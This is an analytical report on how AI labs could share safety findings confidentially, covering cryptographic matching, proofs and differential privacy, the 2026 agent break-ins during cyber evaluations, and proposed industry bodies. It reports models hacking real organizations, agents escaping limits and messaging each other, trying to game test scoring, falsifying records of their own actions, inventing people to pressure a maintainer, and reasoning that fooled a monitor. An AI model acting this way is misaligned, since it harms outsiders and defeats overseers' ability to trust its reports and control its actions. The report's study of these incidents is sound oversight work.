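One version works like a box with two padlocks that the owners can put on in either order. Each lab first turns its failure cases into numbers using the same public formula. Suppose Lab A's cases become 4 and 9, and Lab B's become 4 and 13. Each lab also picks a secret number, 3 for Lab A and 5 for Lab B. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

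Lab A raises its numbers to the power of 3, which gives 18 and 16, and sends them to Lab B. Lab B raises these to the power of 5 and gets 3 and 6. Lab B also raises its own numbers to the power of 5, which gives 12 and 4, and Lab A raises those to the power of 3 and gets 3 and 18. The number 3 appears in both final lists, so the labs share one failure case. The order of the powers makes no difference, so the same case always ends up as the same number. To read Lab B's other entry, Lab A would have to undo Lab B's secret power. With numbers this small it could do that by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or a related kind of mathematics.

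Outside AI, Google's Chrome browser uses a related method to check saved passwords against lists of stolen ones. Labs have not publicly used the method to compare failure cases. Its usefulness is limited because it finds only exact matches, so changing one word of a jailbreak hides the match. Labs could compare categories of failure instead, but broad categories produce false matches and narrow ones reveal more about each lab.

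Private matching reveals only failures that both labs have already found, so a lab that has missed a flaw, and most needs the warning, learns nothing about it. The method is better for confirming a suspicion, because a match shows a lab with one odd output that another lab has seen the same thing.

A lab could also easily cheat by adding thousands of published jailbreaks to its list, including ones it has never tested, to learn which of them its rival has recorded. The labs could make this less effective by limiting the length of each list.

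### Proving a test result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, Anna wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess and would be right half the time, so her chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

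A lab could use the same principle to prove a safety score. It would publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, run the model on an agreed set of prompts and produce a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint refused, say, 980 out of 1,000. Rivals could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Researchers have built systems that do this for AI models, but Schnabl and colleagues describe one from 2024 as orders of magnitude slower than running the test in an enclave. No frontier lab has publicly used such a proof to report a safety result.

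For anyone who trusts the hardware, an attestation gives similar assurance to a cryptographic proof much faster. Neither method stops a lab from choosing which result to prove, so a lab could test many variants of a model and give a valid proof of only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a study of a public leaderboard on which one frontier lab tested 27 private variants of a model and then published the best scorer.

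### Why six labs are too few to hide in

Enclaves and multi-party computation protect each lab's inputs, but the result can still reveal them. Suppose the six members of the Forum each answer yes or no to whether their model has ever tried to copy itself to another computer, and they learn only how many said yes. If the total is zero or six, every member knows how all the others answered. If it is one or five, the lab that answered differently from the rest knows how all the others answered.

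Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to the result, in an amount set by a parameter called epsilon. At epsilon 1, changing one lab's answer can make any published result at most about 2.7 times more or less likely. A rival that thought a particular lab was 50 per cent likely to have said yes could become at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the result.

The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is √2 × *s* ÷ epsilon, where *s* is the most that one contributor can change the result. One lab can change a count of yes answers by 1, so at epsilon 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4, which is large for a count that can't exceed six. If three labs said yes, the published figure, rounded to a whole number, would be right only 39 per cent of the time and wrong by two or more about 22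 per cent of the time. Asking again doesn't help, because each new answer reveals a little more. After twelve monthly surveys at epsilon 1, the combined guarantee would be too weak to be meaningful.

Noise distorts the total much less when the pool is large. Suppose that six labs contribute 10,000 prompts each and their models fail on 600 of the 60,000. One prompt can change the total by only 1, so the same noise would typically produce a figure within a few failures of 600. But this hides whether any single prompt failed, and the labs mostly want to hide how their whole model performed. One lab's results could change the total by up to 10,000, and noise large enough to cover that would have a standard deviation of about 14,000. Even if the labs agreed to count at most 200 failures from each, the standard deviation would be about 283, nearly half the true total. Differential privacy works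 for pools of thousands of users, and it can protect the individual users whose conversations a lab contributes, but it can't hide one lab's results in a pool of six.

A simpler option is for the program to report only whether at least three labs have seen a certain failure. The result would still reveal a little about each lab's data, particularly if the other labs shared theirs with each other, but it would tell every lab whether the problem was probably widespread.

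### False data, and findings that are ideas

None of these methods can detect false figures. In the example with three labs, Lab A could enter 0 failures instead of 12. Labs B and C would then believe the announced total of 27, while Lab A could add back its 12 to get the real total. Lab A would lose no information by lying and would know more than its rivals. The Boston study cannot detect false figures either, but an employer gains little by making its figures look better because nobody outside the company can see them.

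Labs can close part of this gap by running the tests inside an enclave, so that an attested program produces the count instead of a person entering it. A public log of fingerprints, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, would make it harder to test one model and release another. Enclaves help only with tests that the labs can rerun. If an agent broke out of its test environment in the past, an enclave can't show whether the lab recorded it. Somebody would have to inspect the lab to find out, as INPO's teams inspect nuclear plants.

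Somebody also has to think of the calculation in advance. A program that counts attempts to disable monitoring will not detect that the same models have started leaving notes for their successors, but a person reading the transcripts might.

Many of the most valuable safety findings are ideas, such as "rewarding a model for passing its own tests teaches it to fake them". Cryptography can show that two labs have had the same idea, and an enclave can test whether it holds for a second lab's model. But the second lab can't use the idea without learning it, so neither technique can keep it secret from that lab. Sharing it takes a contract, a trusted intermediary or the first lab's willingness to give it away.

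## Did confidential channels carry warnings between labs during the 2026 agent break-ins?

Nothing public shows that the Frontier Model Forum or a government institute carried a warning about the break-ins from one lab to another. One private warning did reach several labs in late July 2026, when Irregular, a contractor that tests their models, told them that the models had broken into real organizations' systems during its tests. Anthropic found its own cases because OpenAI had publicly announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

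### The break-ins and their dates

All the cases below happened during tests of how well a model could hack, usually with its safeguards off to show its full ability.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three Claude models got into the systems of three organizations during tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic later found a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems and a Meta model hacked an outside service, also in Irregular's tests. In another of them, an OpenAI model hacked a website that had the same name as its fictional target, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

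The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test environment. Huxiu's *谷歌承认Gemini在安全测试中自主入侵三家企业* (2026) wrongly attributes it to the contractor Irregular, which had no part in it. While UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) adds that the model invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but he refused.

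| Case | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, Irregular test | January | August | 9 September |
| Three other Claude models, Irregular tests | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Gemini, Irregular test | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Meta model, Irregular test | May | Late July | First week of August |
| OpenAI model, Irregular test | May | Late July at the latest | By 7 August |
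| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier alerts about the agents | 21 July |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK AISI test | 25–28 July | Not public | By 9 September, with full accounts on 23 October |

The May dates for Meta and OpenAI rest on Constantin, who places all the Irregular cases in that month, although Anthropic's began earlier.

No channel could have carried a warning about the Irregular break-ins in the spring, because nobody had detected them. The labs took two months or more to learn what their models had done. Of the three victim organizations in Anthropic's first report, the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

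### How Irregular's warning spread

Irregular is a start-up in Tel Aviv with about 45 employees. In the affected tests, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. On 7 August the company told Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". It later said the same of Google's.

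Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, found its first three cases the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection before the review. If that is right, Anthropic's discovery very probably prompted the warnings that Irregular sent to the other labs before the end of the month. The finding would then have reached three competitors within days, through a contractor whose job was to test models rather than to pass on warnings.

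Labs that did not use Irregular had to wait for the public announcements, and Google's came last. According to Huxiu, Google confirmed its case only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, seven weeks after Irregular's warning. Google says it notified the three companies and federal regulators, and that its model acted appropriately because it stopped when it recognized that the targets were real. When Martin asked whether any other clients were affected, Irregular declined to say, though it later said it had already told Google by then.

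### What a contractor may or must tell its other clients

Irregular's contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell what it had to disclose. In principle, a contractor can warn its other clients about its own systems without revealing what it knows about one client's model. It can normally tell anyone that its test machines could reach the internet, which is all the other clients need to know. If a client's model kept attacking after identifying the target as real, that is the client's secret unless the client publishes it.

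A contractor has a strong reason to warn a client whose own tests went wrong, and the contract may require it, but it has no obvious duty to warn clients whose tests ran properly or labs that never hired it. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that testing contracts cover one engagement at a time. If the contractor discovers three months later that the set-up was wrong, the client may have no agreed right to learn whether its runs were affected. The commentary suggests that every test should leave a "receipt" showing which version ran, with which settings and who approved them. Without such records, a contractor willing to warn others might not know whom to warn.

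I would add two clauses to these contracts. One would give the contractor a fixed time, perhaps three days, to tell every client that used a faulty set-up which runs were affected. The other would let the contractor describe the fault to the Forum and the government institutes, without naming any client, so that labs with other contractors can check for the same mistake.

These clauses would still depend on a company reporting its own error, and the company could lose clients or be sued as a result. Irregular's 14 August account gave no total number of break-ins, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said the account's ambiguous language made several break-ins sound like one. Irregular had reason to describe one fault, since all the cases had the same cause, but a lab assessing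 how its own model might behave needs to know how often other models went on to attack.

### What a working channel would have delivered

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had the most useful information to share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and the next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face.

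So on 6 July OpenAI knew enough to send a confidential warning to a supplier. A working channel would have carried a second message that day to the other Forum members, and to UK AISI, CAISI, METR and contractors such as Irregular, which also test agents. A few sentences would have been enough to explain that agents in a hacking test had escaped their limits and were communicating with one another, and to ask recipients to check their logs and internet connections. The message would probably have qualified under the Forum's agreement, which covers models' ability to act autonomously.

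Anthropic found its first three cases three days after OpenAI's announcement. At the same pace, it would have found them by 9 July, 15 days sooner, if it had been warned on 6 July. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a short technical note is less likely than front-page news to make a company search 141,006 test runs. The warning would also have come too late to prevent the break-ins between January and May.

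A prompt warning might have mattered most to UK AISI. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its own hacking tests, and by the next day it knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. On 25 July UK AISI began testing the same model with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Infobae. In its account of whom it notified on 27 July, Anthropic mentions Irregular and the three victims but not UK AISI. Anthropic may have missed an obvious chance to warn the institute before publishing its findings on 30 July. If it did send a warning, the institute went ahead anyway or could not stop in time.

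OpenAI's delay had a more basic cause. The leaders handling the July alert did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May. An outside channel can't pass on a warning that hasn't reached the right people inside the company. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, but its August summary describes no rule for warning other labs.

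### Did the labs warn each other in other ways?

Anthropic's account is the best evidence that confidential channels carried no warnings, at least before 21 July. Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's public announcement, and it commends OpenAI for publishing. It might have credited a public post to protect a confidential source, but an earlier warning would probably have led it to search earlier. Private answers seem to have been scarce even after the announcement, since executives were still pressing OpenAI in public three days later (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

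OpenAI's (2026) announcement, updated in July, describes in some detail the company's contacts with Hugging Face, the software's maker, the owners of other affected services and its outside advisers. Neither the announcement nor the August summary mentions the Forum or a warning to a competitor. The Forum's publications to September include no statement on the break-ins either, but a private warning might not have been made public.

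I think OpenAI is unlikely to have given its rivals a detailed warning before 20 July, because it did not connect its agents to the attack until then. Private exchanges after that date are much more likely, because security staff at the labs shared an urgent problem and the Forum had given them a legal way to discuss it. Outsiders can't check whether these exchanges happened or what Irregular's notices contained. The Forum could partly settle the question by stating whether and when members exchanged warnings about the break-ins, which would reveal nothing about their models.

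### What the public learned on 26 August

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. Any lab, including those outside the Forum, could read both.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reported the independent investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they stayed for six days in total. They used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. This was far too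 much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

In July OpenAI had said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were impossible to solve properly. OpenAI's August summary discusses both motives. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. This matters to any lab that relies on transcripts to catch misbehaviour.

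OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. The public has only OpenAI's account of those, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used to show that the company had missed several warnings. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public except the scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

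A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash. METR has since proposed that outside investigators also look for causes in a model's training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests shorter initial investigations to establish basic facts.

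| | Private warning | Public investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days, as with Irregular's notices in July | 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement; 87 days after the end of UK AISI's test |
| Who can use it | Only the recipients | Every lab, regulators, victims, and attackers too |
| What it can contain | Unfixed flaws, raw transcripts, details of unreleased models | A sequence of events, counts, causes and selected excerpts |
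| What it usually leaves out | An independent check on the sender's account | Trade secrets, victims' names and flaws that attackers could still use |
| If it is wrong | Recipients may never find out | Outsiders can challenge it, and the lab can correct it for everyone |

An early account of an incident can get its cause wrong. On 30 July Anthropic called its models' break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the targets as simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a fuller analysis, which Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* dates to 9 September. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed, and that the models had misread the evidence in ways that favoured continuing their task. A rival that had received only the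 July version in confidence might have fixed its internet connections without examining its models.

Preparing for outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic find the fourth case, which its first search had missed. Staff came across the transcripts while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of METR's own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller update.

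Anthropic used other labs' public disclosures to build a new test from parts of the Hugging Face attack, and it built another from its own Mythos 5 case. In the second test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its new monitors would have missed the original Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Any lab can now check its own monitors for that weakness, whether or not it belongs to the Forum or hires the same contractor.

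## Would a new industry body do better, and whom would it leave out?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write common rules for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors. It could correct some of the faults exposed by the 2026 break-ins, such as a testing contractor being free not to warn its other clients. But the three companies had not announced a launch by early December 2026, and the reported plan includes no way to pass one lab's findings to another. Meta, many open-weight developers and nearly all smaller labs may not be members at first.

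### From Hassabis's essay to the September plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization, funded by brokerage firms, that writes rules for those firms, inspects them and fines or expels those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave that business.

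Hassabis's body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". At first, labs would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test them for dangerous skills, such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Labs would also work with the body to fix critical flaws found after release, but Hassabis does not describe a way to warn other labs about them.

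Demis Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power to block a release from its first day, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the aviation regulator.

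The Trump administration considered a version under SEC oversight, then let it stall. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

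OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported the body's name and a target launch of late 2026 or early 2027, citing people familiar with the matter. No lab appears to have announced a launch since, and no major outlet has reported one. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. He was still calling for international standards on 4 December, at a Buckingham Palace reception for AI principles that King Charles is promoting, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

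### What the authority could add

According to 李, the working group envisions the authority supporting outside testing of models before release, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, settling how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certifying auditors.

The value of an incident rule depends on when it requires a lab to report. A rule that covered only harm to outsiders would have required nothing of OpenAI until 20 July, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. A rule that covered any agent escaping its limits would have required a report about two weeks earlier, before the attack began. The rule would also have to say who receives the reports. If labs reported to the authority, its staff would learn of dangers that several labs shared, but would need permission to warn the other labs. If labs reported to CAISI instead, the authority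 would contribute only a common form. The trouble that hospitals' patient safety organizations had in combining their reports suggests that even a common form would be useful.

When Irregular's faulty set-up let models reach the internet, each lab depended on whatever its own contract required the company to disclose. No single lab can fix this, but a certifier could make every testing contractor promise to tell all affected clients within days of finding such a fault. Contractors would have a strong reason to agree if the largest labs hired only certified firms.

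The certifier would need to be independent of the firms it certifies, just as evaluators need to be independent of the labs. 李 reports that the working group had discussed Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a possible scientific adviser, although it had not yet approached some of the people on its lists. METR would be an obvious early candidate for certification. Another possible adviser was Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Conflicts like these will be hard to avoid because few people understand frontier testing well. The certifier would therefore need rules to keep advisers out of decisions about their own organizations.

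The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or, if so, how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to them. An authority that tested every lab's models could, as government institutes can now, try an attack that worked on one lab's model against another's. It would also hold unreleased models or their secrets from all the leading companies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

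Nguyen and colleagues want such a body to sort its findings from the start into public ratings, findings confidential to the lab, and classified details. If "confidential to the lab" means the lab that built the model, this scheme has no category for a flaw that other labs need to know about but the public should not yet see. Adding one, with rules on who is told and how soon, would turn a standards body into a trusted intermediary.

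The Forum already does part of this job, and no one has announced how it would work with the new authority. The Forum would most likely keep relaying confidential warnings while the authority wrote rules and certified auditors. That would fit the Forum's view that companies share less when sharing can trigger a duty to report. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the plan and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution.

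### The price of keeping quiet

FINRA can punish its members, and the authority's power to do so is undefined. In the payoff example from the first section, two labs preferred mutual sharing to mutual silence, yet each did better by staying silent whatever it expected of the other. Suppose that a body fines a lab an amount *f* for each finding it withholds, and detects a fraction *q* of them. The expected fine, *qf*, makes silence less attractive whether or not the other lab shares. The condition for sharing was 5*p* − 2 > 4*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other lab reciprocates. It becomes

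5*p* − 2 > 4*p* − *qf*, or *p* > 2 − *qf*.

If the body detects one withheld finding in ten, a lab that is certain its rival will share does equally well by sharing or withholding when the fine is 10, and that fine rises to 20 if the lab is certain its rival will withhold. Mutual sharing is worth 3 on the same scale, so the fines would have to be large unless inspectors became much better at detecting withheld findings.

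FINRA's record suggests that an industry-funded body would struggle to set fines that high. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply, according to Kahn. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on its board, a safeguard that the September reports do not mention for the AI authority.

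A lab that fell out with the authority could leave and keep selling its models, unless Congress or a regulator required membership to do business. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the safety non-profit LawZero, accepts that starting with voluntary rules is pragmatic but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and to let the government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Democratic gains in the November elections have made such a law more likely. It could give the authority the legal backing it lacks, or make much of its work unnecessary.

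### Three alternatives

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and does not identify the auditors. At a later meeting with officials, the companies agreed to have the internal team and outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they aim to have minimum standards for their controls and to hold their board committees' first compliance reviews, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

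The companies are therefore due to hire auditors before anyone certifies them. Each auditor reports its findings to the board of the company that hired it, so there is no channel for telling the other companies about a flaw. The closest the accord comes to sharing is its promise of regular meetings on standards and best practices. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a passage accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, did not sign the accord.

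**An AI sharing centre.** The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from CAISI and the White House's cybersecurity office. American banks and electricity companies have used similar centres since around the turn of the century, and hospitals since about 2010. When a member reports an attack, analysts remove details that would identify the member and warn the others. The plan aimed to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so a power company could learn of a weakness in an AI tool it uses. Sharing this widely would help companies that use AI but make labs warier of reporting a jailbreak they had not yet fixed. A centre for security threats would also have little reason to handle reports of a model lying to its developers. GOLD EAGLE,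 the clearinghouse that the administration set up in 2026, may have taken over some of the centre's intended work.

In November 2026 Canada, France and four other countries signed the Paris call, a declaration on AI safety, with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, partly "to formulate collective responses to emerging threats". That wording suggests warnings should go to other signatories, but BetaKit gives no deadline or procedure for sending them. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

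| | Standards Authority | AI sharing centre | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without government oversight | Department of Homeland Security, as proposed | Each company polices itself; officials meet the signatories | No operating body reported |
| Who may join | Undecided; the authority would define "frontier" | Aimed at critical infrastructure | Six companies have signed | Open to more countries and companies |
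| Is sharing required? | Rules on reporting incidents, but no known duty to warn rivals | No | No, only regular meetings on standards | Companies promise early warnings |
| Enforcement | Not set out | None proposed | No penalties, though the FTC might act on broken promises | Unclear |
| Legal protection | No special shield; the 2015 cybersecurity Act for cyber warnings | The 2015 Act for cyber warnings | None added | None reported |

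The accord's enforcement entry rests on an argument relayed in the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The FTC can punish companies that deceive the public, so it might act against a lab that broke a public promise. A company could reduce that risk by promising less, which is a drawback of relying on voluntary statements. The FTC might also act against an American company that ignored the Paris call's warning promise, though that promise has no deadline, which makes it hard to break.

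The Paris call would do the most for sharing if its signatories kept to it, since it is the only one of the four that both promises warnings and includes smaller developers. It is also the vaguest. The authority would be better placed to write a workable procedure, because its founders run the models and employ the people who find the flaws.

### Rules written by competitors

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing the rules for everyone else. According to 李, the authority would leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of evaluations, but its standards could apply to them once their models crossed the threshold.

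Companies have used American standards bodies against competitors before. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires in buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a model electrical code that many states adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and the association rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law for their actions inside a private association. An AI authority could face a similar suit if its founders set a benchmark that happened to burden their competitors.

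A 2004 law gives the founders a reason to let others in. It protects standards organizations from being found automatically in violation of antitrust law and, if they notify the government, from triple damages. But it covers only organizations with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, so an authority run by three labs would probably not qualify. It also does not protect the companies that take part. This protection is narrower than the exemption the labs have sought, but a more open body could get it without waiting for Congress.

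The founders' best reply is that a capability threshold applies to everyone equally and leaves small developers alone. Hassabis's version would also have put open-source representatives on the board, though it is not known whether the September plan kept those seats. Meta is in an odd position because Zuckerberg's competitors control the remaining version and, if 李 is right, he helped stop the one with government oversight.

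Equal rules can still fit some companies badly. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers can add a filter overnight, search its logs and cut off a dangerous user. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded it, so it could not obey a rule to fix critical flaws after release. Closed labs can argue that open models therefore need stricter testing before release. Open-weight developers can reply that their models let outsiders find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden, and let defenders work without a vendor's restrictions. They can cite a July example from a Fortune headline in Kahn's newsletter, in which Hugging Face said it had turned to a Chinese model to fight off the attack because the guardrails on American models got in its way. Any rule on fixing flaws will favor one side, so I think open-weight developers should have votes on the authority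 from the start.

### Developers who never get the warning

Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities from the review process. This spares them the cost, but unless the authority makes other arrangements, they also won't receive what its members learn. A university group training a model by a method that several labs have found dangerous would have no way of knowing that. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that smaller companies had already complained about being shut out of the government's discussions with the largest labs.

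Chinese developers would be the hardest to include. Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost equalled the best American models in July, so it might well meet a frontier benchmark, and Hassabis says his framework could apply to models from any country. Moonshot could then face the authority's tests without any say in them. Yet the American labs are unlikely to share jailbreaks with Moonshot, because one purpose of their current sharing is to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Export controls may also forbid some exchanges.

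Keeping the group small does protect secrets. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaking a finding, independently of the others. If a lab warns five others, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent. With 60 recipients, it is about 45 per cent. But a leak does less harm once the most widely used models have been fixed. The authority could send a working jailbreak to the few labs able to fix those models, then warn everyone else once they have done so. A late warning is better for outsiders than none, though a delay of months could leave an open-weight model exposed for most of its useful life.

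Britain may try another way to widen the group. The government wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory coalition of willing countries, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is due to present his ideas in Florida later in December, according to The National. Any such coalition would face the same choice between a small membership and a wide one.

### Would private sharing replace publication?

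A lab that has privately warned its main competitors may feel less need to publish. Private warnings have displaced some public ones in the nuclear industry, where the American regulator held back notices because INPO had already warned the plants. Publishing also carries risks that private sharing avoids, such as bad press and lawsuits. If private warnings became routine, academics and journalists could lose the material they use to check the labs' claims, and developers outside the group would lose their only source of warnings.

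Labs answer that some findings would help attackers if published. They are plainly right about a prompt that makes a model give usable instructions for growing a pathogen. Test questions also lose their value once they are public, which is why Hassabis wants the authority to build a secret set. But these arguments don't apply to a flaw that every affected lab has fixed, to the number of incidents in a year, or to the discovery that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive. The remaining reasons to keep such findings secret are mostly commercial.

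Software companies handle a similar conflict with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, tells the maker privately and normally gives it 90 days to issue a fix before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker time to repair the flaw and prevents it from ignoring the problem indefinitely. The authority could adopt the same default for safety findings and require any lab that wanted more time to justify the delay to someone outside the industry.

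This rule would be hard to apply to jailbreaks, because often no complete fix exists. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it examined, so a promise to publish once the flaw is fixed could mean never publishing. The authority would have to apply the deadline separately to each part of a finding. After 90 days it could publish the type of technique, the number of labs affected and whether their defences had improved, but withhold the prompt. With so few labs, even this summary might let readers guess which company was slowest to act, and labs would probably object most to that risk.
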